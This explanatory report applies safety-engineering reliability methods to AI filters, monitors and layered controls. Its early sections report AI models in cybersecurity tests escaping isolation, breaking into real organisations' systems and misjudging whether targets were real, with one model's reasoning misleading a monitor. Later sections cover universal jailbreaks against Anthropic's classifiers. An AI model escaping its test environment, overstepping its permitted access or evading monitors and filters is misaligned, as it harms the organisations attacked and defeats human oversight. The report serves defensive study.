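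Anthropic published that account on 30 July, after finding that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environments had left the internet open without either knowing. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, so some tests had lacked their main control about six months before anyone noticed. It believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

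Isolation was therefore almost a sole item in the fuel-plant sense. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been largely relying on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants its own staff and its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the tests as they run. Verifying the isolation beforehand is equivalent to testing an idle valve before a delivery, and it would probably have caught an open connection.

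The models' own judgement does not appear to be a reliable second control. One model stopped its attack after reasoning that the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same test, it continued the attack in most cases. In July, Anthropic had explained the incidents mainly as operational failures. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, the model's written reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's newer monitors to conclude that the environment was a simulation. STPA is designed to find interactions like this, where a monitor reads the reasoning it is supposed to read but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

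According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past their isolation in July, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the test environment depended on a shared internal service that had an outside connection and flaws the company did not know about.

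OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they offered no protection here because it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

People had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw models communicating without permission and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company found a serious compromise of the shared service and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the models found a new way out the next day. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. In STPA's terms, the failure to order a shutdown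 in June was an unsafe control action.

A register might not have prevented this, because no entry could have listed flaws that were still unknown. But a careful entry for the isolation would have listed the shared service as a dependency, and the removal test would have shown how few other controls kept the models from reaching the internet while the monitors were off. If the entry had also stated what to do when isolation failed, the on-call staff would have had a reason to stop the run in June. OpenAI has since introduced a similar rule. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

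Gaps in coverage can also occur outside cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping make biological weapons, but did not run the filters on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A register entry that named the filters but not where they ran would have looked correct throughout those eleven months.

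## How much reliability can be shown for a learned component?

Filters against biological-weapons requests are usually trained models. Most of the evidence that such a filter meets its reliability target has to come from testing, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training.

For conventional software, a run of failure-free tests supports a claim about the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if the tests are independent and resemble real use, the testers recognise every failure, and the program stays the same. All these conditions are harder to meet for a trained model, and it is also harder to specify what the model should do.

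### Saying what counts as a failure

Adelard points out that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead of using AI. Developers instead set a broad requirement, such as finding the people in a photograph, and collect examples. The examples serve as the real specification, and they may contain unintended patterns. A model meant to find abnormalities in X-rays could learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal ones. It would do well in tests on images from the same collection and badly elsewhere.

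Without a full specification, testers also lose some of their usual shortcuts. Someone testing the tank's shut-off program can try levels just below and just above the trip point, and infer that the program handles the other levels correctly. But AI models can fail far from any boundary that a tester would think to test. Measures like aviation's code coverage do not help much either. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a neural network's neurons a set of tests activates, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) reports that early experiments found no significant correlation between such counts and a model's performance.

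A narrow task is easier to specify. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a self-driving vehicle that must recognise stop signs. The analysis starts with the number of signs the vehicle may safely miss per 1,000 miles and uses this to set a limit on the chance of missing any one sign. The camera records many frames as the vehicle approaches, so the designers also decide in how many of them the model must detect the sign for the vehicle to stop in time. They arrive at two requirements that a tester can check: the model must detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and it must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

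### Repeated frames and wrong labels

Frames of the same sign are not independent tests. Suppose the vehicle passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and records 20 frames of each. The model misses 5% of the 4,000 frames, so it meets the 95% requirement. If the misses are evenly spread, the model misses one frame of each sign and the vehicle stops every time. But if ten of the signs are damaged and the model misses them in all 20 frames, the vehicle drives through them.

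The tester should therefore count signs, not frames. If the model detected all 200 signs, the tests would support a PFD of about 0.015 at 95% confidence. Counting all 4,000 frames as separate tests would give about 0.00075, which is 20 times lower than the evidence supports.

The testers also need to know the right answer for each image. In Hawkins's example, trained staff draw a box around every sign by hand, and someone checks a random sample of their work. Adelard expects most AI tests to need a person to label the expected answer or review the model's output, and doubts this is practical on a large scale.

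Even a small number of wrong labels can matter more than the failures the testers are looking for. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 46 times in the 4,603 tests needed to support a PFD of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Testers can re-examine those cases, but that will not reveal cases where the model and the label are both wrong, which are likely if the same people labelled the training and test images.

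### Do the test images represent the road?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that test sets cannot establish a vision model's failure rate in most domains. They define a model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over every image it could receive in use. By one very conservative estimate, a camera could capture 10⁴⁰⁰ different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels.

Nobody can list all these images and pick some at random. Instead, developers search the internet or take photographs until they have enough images of each kind, which pollsters call quota sampling. The images that are easiest to find may be the easiest for the model, such as photographs taken in good light. Image classifiers trained on two popular datasets did much worse on new test images, even though researchers had collected them in the same way as the original test images.

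For a sample of *n* images from a population of *N*, the expected squared error in the measured accuracy is

MSE = E[ρ²] × (*N* − 1)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) × σ²

Here σ² measures how much the model's results vary from image to image, and Goldman and Tsotsos set it to its highest possible value, 1/4. The correlation ρ shows whether the developers were more likely to choose images that the model gets right. E[ρ²] is the average of ρ² over the samples the developers might have drawn. With random sampling, this average is about 1/*N*, and the error shrinks as the sample grows.

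Goldman and Tsotsos then assume a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists consider small, and a sample of half the population. The squared error is 0.01 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. The measured accuracy would typically be wrong by up to about 5 percentage points. If the population contained 10²⁰ images, a sample of 5 × 10¹⁹ would be no more accurate than a random sample of 100.

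The half-the-population figure is less informative than it looks, because the paper's own bound on ρ² rules out a correlation of 0.1 when the sample is a tiny part of the population. With a billion images out of 10²⁰, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.000003. But even a correlation that small could make the measured accuracy wrong by 50 percentage points. Keeping the error within 5 points would require a correlation below about 0.0000003, and nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone. The argument still works without the half-the-population figure, because collecting more images in the same biased way does not remove the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

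Engineers at a nuclear reactor can list the kinds of fault that would trigger its protection system and estimate how often each occurs. Nobody has such a list for street scenes or the questions people ask a chatbot.

### Ways to make the problem smaller

One way to show reliability is to make a narrower claim. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that a hospital could collect every X-ray it takes in a year and treat them as a random sample of its future X-rays, as long as its X-rays don't change much. The reliability claim would then cover only that hospital.

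The hospital might then be able to show a modest PFD. Suppose the model must flag a condition that appears in 1% of X-rays. Only those X-rays count as demands on the model. Supporting a PFD of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 299 demands without a failure, so the hospital would need about 30,000 X-rays, each with a reliable diagnosis. A trained model will probably miss a few. If it misses 3 of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays that show the condition, the hospital can claim a PFD of about 0.008 at the same confidence, rather than the observed 0.003.

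Developers can also restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Hawkins lists six features of the road environment: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. Covering every combination for each class would take at least 74,304 images. Some combinations are impossible in practice, but Hawkins reports that the dataset had too few images with heavy rain.

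The developers in the example fill this gap with simulated images. They use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and they check a random sample of the results. They can also increase the simulated haze until the model no longer meets its required score, to find out when the vehicle should stop relying on it. Adelard accepts simulated data as a supplement, but warns that even detailed simulations leave things out and that nobody can predict how these omissions will affect a trained model.

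When a test set includes extra images of difficult conditions, the average result no longer matches real use. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of driving but in half of the test images, and the model misses 10% of signs in fog and 0.1% otherwise. It will miss about 5% of signs in the test and about 0.2% on the road. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the two results by how often fog occurs on the road, which they must learn from another source.

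A runtime check is another option. Hawkins's vehicle can reject images that are too dark or noisy and switch to a safe state, and engineers can test a brightness limit much as they would test any other instrument. Trained detectors for unfamiliar images are less dependable. Goldman and Tsotsos note that developers evaluate these detectors on test sets, so the sampling problem applies to them too. They add that a car on a highway cannot stop seeing while it waits for a familiar image.

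Evidence from use usefully reflects real inputs in their real proportions. But plant faults and sensor failures, when the model may matter most, make up a very small fraction of real data.

Assessors of conventional software can also take some confidence from how engineers developed it. Adelard expects this to help less with AI, because development methods are still changing quickly and because good practice removes faults less reliably from a model than from a program.

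### When the model changes

Engineers who change an ordinary program can trace which other parts depend on the change and retest them. Predicting the effect of a change is currently infeasible for all but the simplest AI models, according to Adelard. If developers retrain a model to correct its mistakes in fog, its behaviour may also change in sunshine. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can change the result significantly.

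Adelard therefore expects almost any change to the data, algorithm or training process to require complete revalidation of the model. As with a repaired program, the count of failure-free tests then restarts from zero, though the old results may still be some evidence that the training method works.

The evidence can also stop being valid even if the model does not change. If the vehicle gets a new camera, the old test images may no longer resemble what the model receives. Adelard advises operators to consider, before building a system, whether they can keep repeating this work for as long as the system is in use.

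Repeated training can make test results misleading as well. Developers often train many versions of a model and choose among those that pass. Suppose they train 100 versions, each with a PFD of 0.001, and give each its own 4,603 random tests. Each version has a 1% chance of passing them all, so there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If the developers report only that version's result, they will overstate its reliability.

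Hawkins's example guards against this with a separate set of verification images, prepared by people who did not develop the model. The protection weakens if the model fails verification and the developers use the results to improve it, because they then begin to fit the model to the verification images too.

### When someone looks for the failures

The demands considered so far do not depend on the model's weaknesses. Fog, for example, forms regardless of how well a sign detector handles it. But a person who wants forbidden information from a chatbot can try again after each refusal and keep using whatever works.

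An average failure rate does not give the probability of failure on demand (PFD) under attack. A filter that misses 1% of the harmful requests in a test set may miss far more in use. Suppose an attacker has found what developers call a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. If that attacker sends 50 of a day's 100 harmful requests, all 50 may get through.

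Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, express this as a lower limit on the expected loss from each use of a model:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker obtains a forbidden output, and λ is the least harm that such an output does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of the attackers succeed, forbidden outputs occur in at least one use in 20,000, whatever the filter's average error rate. Estimating σ is the hard part, because σ depends on the attackers' skill and patience and may rise suddenly when someone publishes an attack method.

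Testers can instead measure how much expert effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, as specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

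These times apply only to the subject tested. Davies says one model took about 5 hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributes the improvements to developers' effort and investment, and finds that more capable models are only slightly more resistant.

Expert effort is useful for comparing safeguards, but it can't replace σ in the calculation without assumptions about who will attack. Seven hours may be enough to discourage a casual user, but a well-funded group could easily spend that long. The figure also covers only the first discovery, and the next person may copy the method in minutes.

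### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published both kinds of measurement for the filters it builds to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the user's request, and another scored the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop the answer partway through.

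Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype by using one universal jailbreak to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered payments of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Some people extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

One report did appear to succeed. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but a software error let the model send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) before it stopped. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

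The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a new version. In automated tests that included new kinds of attack, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and used 23.7% more compute. Because it is a different system, the thousands of hours spent attacking the prototype are not direct evidence that the new version is reliable.

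Further testing revealed weaknesses in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors and compares them with a version of the old one. The main change was to judge each answer together with the request that led to it. The latest version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in two stages. A linear probe, a detector that needs very little compute, reads the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

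The testers this time had eight forbidden questions, and Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed enough answers to more than five. Another language model grades the answers, and an answer is detailed enough if it scores at least half as well as one from an unprotected model.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
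|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Latest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the latest version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

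The refusal rate is the strongest of these figures. Anthropic ran the latest version on real traffic in a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. The rate of false refusals can't have been higher than that, and was presumably lower, since some of the flagged requests were probably harmful. The trial could not show how many of the requests the system let through were harmful.

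The evidence about attacks is weaker. If the latest version were no better than the previous design, the testers would have been expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, although one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

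The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts counts how often testers discovered a new method. A PFD would have to count every time someone used that method, so the rate also shouldn't be read as a PFD of 0.000005. The closest figure for blocked attempts comes from a probe tested alone. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had not chosen those exchanges with the probe in mind, so the result is closer to an average error rate than to performance under attack.

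Stronger attackers may do better than the paid testers. Experts outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report such jailbreaks for the latest version. Its probe uses the internal activity of one model, so a new Claude model would need a new probe and new tests.

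### A proof about perfect guardrails

Better engineering might reduce these failures but cannot always remove them. In a preprint dated November 2026, Amer and colleagues prove that, under certain idealised assumptions, no perfect filter can exist for some rules. The result follows from much older theorems about what computers can calculate.

In the proof, a rule is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that blocks or passes each text. The proof assumes that the model can produce every finite text. A rule is "decidable" if some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search for the phrases.

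A ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable, meaning that no guard can always tell whether a program violates it. A program could run a calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends, and no method can determine for every calculation whether it will end.

Under these assumptions, a perfect guard exists only if the rule is decidable. If an undecidable rule had a perfect guard, we could use the guard to check any text against the rule. The model can produce every text, so a long enough search would find a prompt that leads to the one being checked. The guard's verdict on that prompt and text would show whether the text is forbidden. This procedure would decide the rule, which is impossible because the rule is undecidable.

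Every guard for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions, and a perfect guard is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them very rarely. Suppose 99.9% of a model's outputs come from an enormous but finite list of texts. A guard could pass the harmless texts on the list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. This only shows that such a guard exists, since no general method can identify the harmless texts on the list when the rule is undecidable. But it means the proof sets no minimum error rate. The proof is consistent with a real filter that misses one harmful request in ten or one in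 a million.

The main assumption also fails for real models that stop at a maximum length. They can produce only a finite number of texts, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though perhaps nobody knows how to build it.

Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker. They also find that perfect enforcement is possible when the harm is a specific action, such as a command to open a valve. A monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can block exactly that command. This is a good reason to rely, where possible, on a system's permissions rather than on a filter that must predict what a text will lead to.

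### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions across industries. According to Adelard, it discusses using AI within a safety function, protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, and using AI to design safety functions. It also describes methods for testing AI and limiting the effects of its errors. As a technical report, it provides guidance and does not set requirements. Adelard's summary mentions no failure rate that a developer could claim by following the report.

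ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to road vehicles and is more demanding. As Hawkins explains, developers must trace each requirement for the AI to a safety need, justify their choice of technology, and look for gaps in their data that could make the system unsafe. Each test must have a stated pass mark. If the AI meets its requirements only in some conditions, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the wider system, who can then add other protection.

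Hawkins's example shows that ISO/PAS 8800 allows numerical targets. Besides meeting the 95% target for frames, the model must achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. It isn't a PFD, and a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the model misses one sign in ten. To use the model in an accident-frequency calculation, an analyst would still need to know how often it misses a sign entirely on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

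## Do layered AI controls fail together?

Testing can rarely show that a single trained filter is very reliable, so AI companies usually put several controls in a row and count on at least one to work. Suppose a company screens requests to a chatbot with two filters, each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05. Multiplying the PFDs, as in the accident-frequency equation, gives 0.0025, so one harmful request in 400 should get past both.

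As with the tank's safeguards, multiplying the filters' PFDs is valid only if the filters fail independently. The requests that the first filter misses may be the hard ones. If the second filter misses 23% of those, the joint PFD is 0.05 × 0.23 = 0.0115.

### The beta factor

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It takes two similar controls with the same PFD, *p*, and assumes that a fraction β of each control's failures come from causes that disable both:

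joint PFD = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both controls fail for separate reasons. With *p* = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the joint PFD is 0.01 + 0.04² = 0.0116, about 4.6 times the 0.0025 for independent filters. At that rate, the two filters together let through about one harmful request in 86.

| β | Joint PFD if each control has 0.05 | Joint PFD if each control has 0.001 |
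|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0025 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 0.00010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0116 | 0.00020 |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 0.00050 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Shared causes raise the joint PFD by a larger factor when the individual controls are more reliable. At β = 0.2, two controls with PFDs of 0.001 have a joint PFD about 200 times higher than the product of their PFDs. Adding more copies does not help much. If the shared causes also disable a third filter, adding it to the first pair only lowers the joint PFD from 0.0116 to about 0.0101, because the shared term stays at 0.01.

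Two filters can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are well disguised, and each filter misses 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each filter's PFD is still 0.05. Even if chance alone decides which disguised requests each filter misses, the two filters together miss

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169

of all harmful requests, which corresponds to a β of about 0.31.

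For filters as weak as these, a developer can measure the joint PFD by running both on the same harmful requests. Out of 10,000 requests, about 25 would get past both filters if they were independent, and about 116 if β were 0.2. Very reliable controls would need too many tests for this method. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply two PFDs of 10⁻⁴ and claim 10⁻⁸. Checking that claim at 95% confidence would take about 300 million failure-free tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the highest levels of reliability.

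### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Backups work well for hardware partly because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by NASA, points out that backups don't necessarily work as well against mistakes in software design. Supporters of N-version programming, which uses voting among separately written programs, hoped the programmers would make different mistakes.

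*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs. Students wrote the programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to examine simulated radar data and determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

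Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied about 126 inputs with shared failures.

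Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all of those, so it gave no protection against the Virginia program's failures. Multiplying their failure rates would predict a joint failure about once in three million inputs, but the actual rate was about once in 3,000.

The student programmers had often misunderstood the same part of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs.

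Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that it used small classroom programs with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited an experiment of their own at UCLA that found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the newer UCLA experiment had tested independence. It had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs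 failed independently.

The criticism about scale is stronger. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines and solved one problem, and Knight and Leveson had warned that the result might not extend to other software. They also never claimed that N-version programming was useless. A majority vote among three of their programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton later showed that using several versions can still bring useful gains when their failures are not independent.

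### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

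| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

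These percentages are not values of β, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. A filter can miss a harmful request only by letting it through, so two filters that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. A developer needs to know how often both filters miss the same request.

Questions that every model gets wrong are closer to a failure of every layer at once. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models and found that all of them failed on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 models failed independently and each were right only half the time, they would all fail on about one question in 33,000. Some of these shared failures may be mistakes in the answer key, and exam questions are a poor substitute for attacks on a filter.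 Still, the gap is so large that a developer should not assume that layers fail independently without testing for it.

A majority vote among the 15 models on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Filters can instead block a request if any one of them flags it. Only one filter then has to detect the danger, but false alarms add up. If each of three filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the system may block almost 3% of them.

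Shared errors can also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A company that uses a language model to judge whether its filter has failed could undercount the failures for the same reason.

### What AI controls have in common

Controls can also share parts of the system around them. The examples below are hypothetical.

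| Shared cause | How it could defeat several controls |
|---|---|
| Base model | A company builds its assistant, filter and monitor from one model, and all three misread the same unusual phrasing |
| Training data | Two filters learn from the same public examples, which include no attacks in a rare language |
| Prompt | Two reviewing models get the same instructions, which leave out a type of harm |
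| Cloud service | An outage stops both filters, and the assistant keeps answering without them |
| Configuration | One setting exempts a group of users from every filter |
| Deferential reviewer | A person approves a draft because the software has already passed it |

A configuration fault can push β, the fraction of a control's failures that it shares with the other layers, close to 1. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, and a second filter controlled by the same setting would not have run either.

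The imaginary hospital example shows why the reviewer belongs in the table. The hospital estimates 0.073 harmful doses a year, against a limit of 0.1, by assuming that the pharmacist misses 10% of the dangerous drafts that reach the review. If the pharmacist relaxes because the filter has already checked the dose, and misses 30% of them, the estimate rises to 0.22, more than twice the limit. The hospital meets its limit only if the pharmacist misses less than about 14%. To measure the pharmacist's miss rate, the hospital would have to test the pharmacist in the usual working conditions on the kinds of error that get past the filter.

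### A three-layer proposal

A position paper from May 2026 tries to avoid the independence assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the example of a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, and three layers of control check the plan and the robot's actions:

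1. The user layer compares the plan with the instructions and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether conditions are suitable, and might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
3. The functional layer limits the robot's speed and force and prevents collisions while it moves.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least these three stages, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. For example, inspecting the plan cannot reveal that someone will step into the corridor.

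The layers do not back each other up, since each checks something different and the robot is safe only if all three work. The formula therefore multiplies chances of success:

P(safe) = P(user layer works) × P(operational layer works, given that the user layer has) × P(functional layer works, given that both others have)

This is correct whether or not the failures are independent. But overlapping failures have the opposite effect here to the one they have on backups. Suppose each of two controls fails 10% of the time.

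| Arrangement | Chance of harm if failures never overlap | If failures are independent | If failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups: harm needs both to fail | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Separate requirements: harm needs only one to fail | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

Whether independence is a cautious assumption therefore depends on how the controls are arranged. For two filters meant to catch the same request, assuming independence is usually optimistic.

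The paper reports no experiments, and all the probabilities in its example are illustrative. Bensalem and colleagues chose some of them with other researchers' measurements in mind.

| Quantity | Value assumed | Related measurement cited |
|---|---|---|
| User layer works | 0.95 | One guard for web agents identified 90.1% of the relevant rules |
| Operational layer works | 0.90 | Language models missed 12% of out-of-scope questions, and 71% when testers disguised them |
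| Functional layer works | 0.92 | Robot experiments found fewer safety violations, but the paper cites no failure rate |
| Operational layer works, given the user layer | 0.94 | None |
| Functional layer works, given both others | 0.96 | None |

The formula gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857, compared with 0.787 under independence. The whole improvement comes from assuming that the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. Bensalem and colleagues say this assumption may not be true of a real system.

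The example is also inconsistent. A second exact formula, which adds up the failures and corrects for overlaps, should give the same answer as the first but gives 0.826. The assumed 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, but the second formula uses 2%. The paper also gives 0.830 as a lower limit on the chance of safety, which is higher than the 0.826 from the exact formula. This is actually an upper limit, because its formula ignores runs in which all three layers fail. These errors do not affect the case for conditional probabilities, but they show how easily an analyst can enter figures that could not all be true.

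An analyst who doesn't know how the layers' failures overlap can add the three separate probabilities and subtract 2, which gives a safe minimum of 0.77 for the probability that all three layers work. To get a more precise estimate, a developer would have to measure each layer on runs where the earlier layers had worked, and repeat the measurements whenever the model changes. Standard statistical methods do not fit these runs well, because each step depends on the ones before it.

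### Reducing the overlap

Using models from different companies helps, but probably less than one might hope. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that when two models of average accuracy both get one of the Hugging Face questions wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share a company and an architecture, and about 40% if they share neither. By chance, they would do so 13% of the time.

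The two most accurate filters may not make the best pair. Suppose two filters each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05, but share enough weaknesses to give the pair a joint PFD of 0.0116. Replacing the second with a less accurate filter, with a PFD of 0.15, would lower the joint PFD to 0.0075 if the new filter failed independently of the first. The developer can't tell which pair is better by looking at how the filters are built. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separates these questions for programs written by language models, measuring both how different the code is and whether it fails on the same inputs.

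A check that uses no machine learning removes many of the shared causes of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft with a conventional navigation system that takes over if the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace. But the check also needs its own source of information. If a self-driving car's safety monitor uses the same picture of the road as the driving system, neither will react to a pedestrian missing from it.

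A system with separate sensors can still fail because of the software that combines their data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its laser sensor detected her soon afterwards. But the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

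Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an arrangement like that in nuclear plants, where a limiting system acts before an emergency shutdown is needed. A car could have a second AI system to catch most of the first one's mistakes, and simple emergency braking as the last resort. The safety argument would rest mainly on the braking, while the second AI would make sudden stops rarer. But simple braking can't prevent every kind of accident.

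Physical limits are harder for a shared software fault to defeat. A motor too weak to injure someone protects the care-home residents from excessive force even if all three layers misjudge the situation. It does not stop a robot from entering the wrong room, and no comparable limit exists for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

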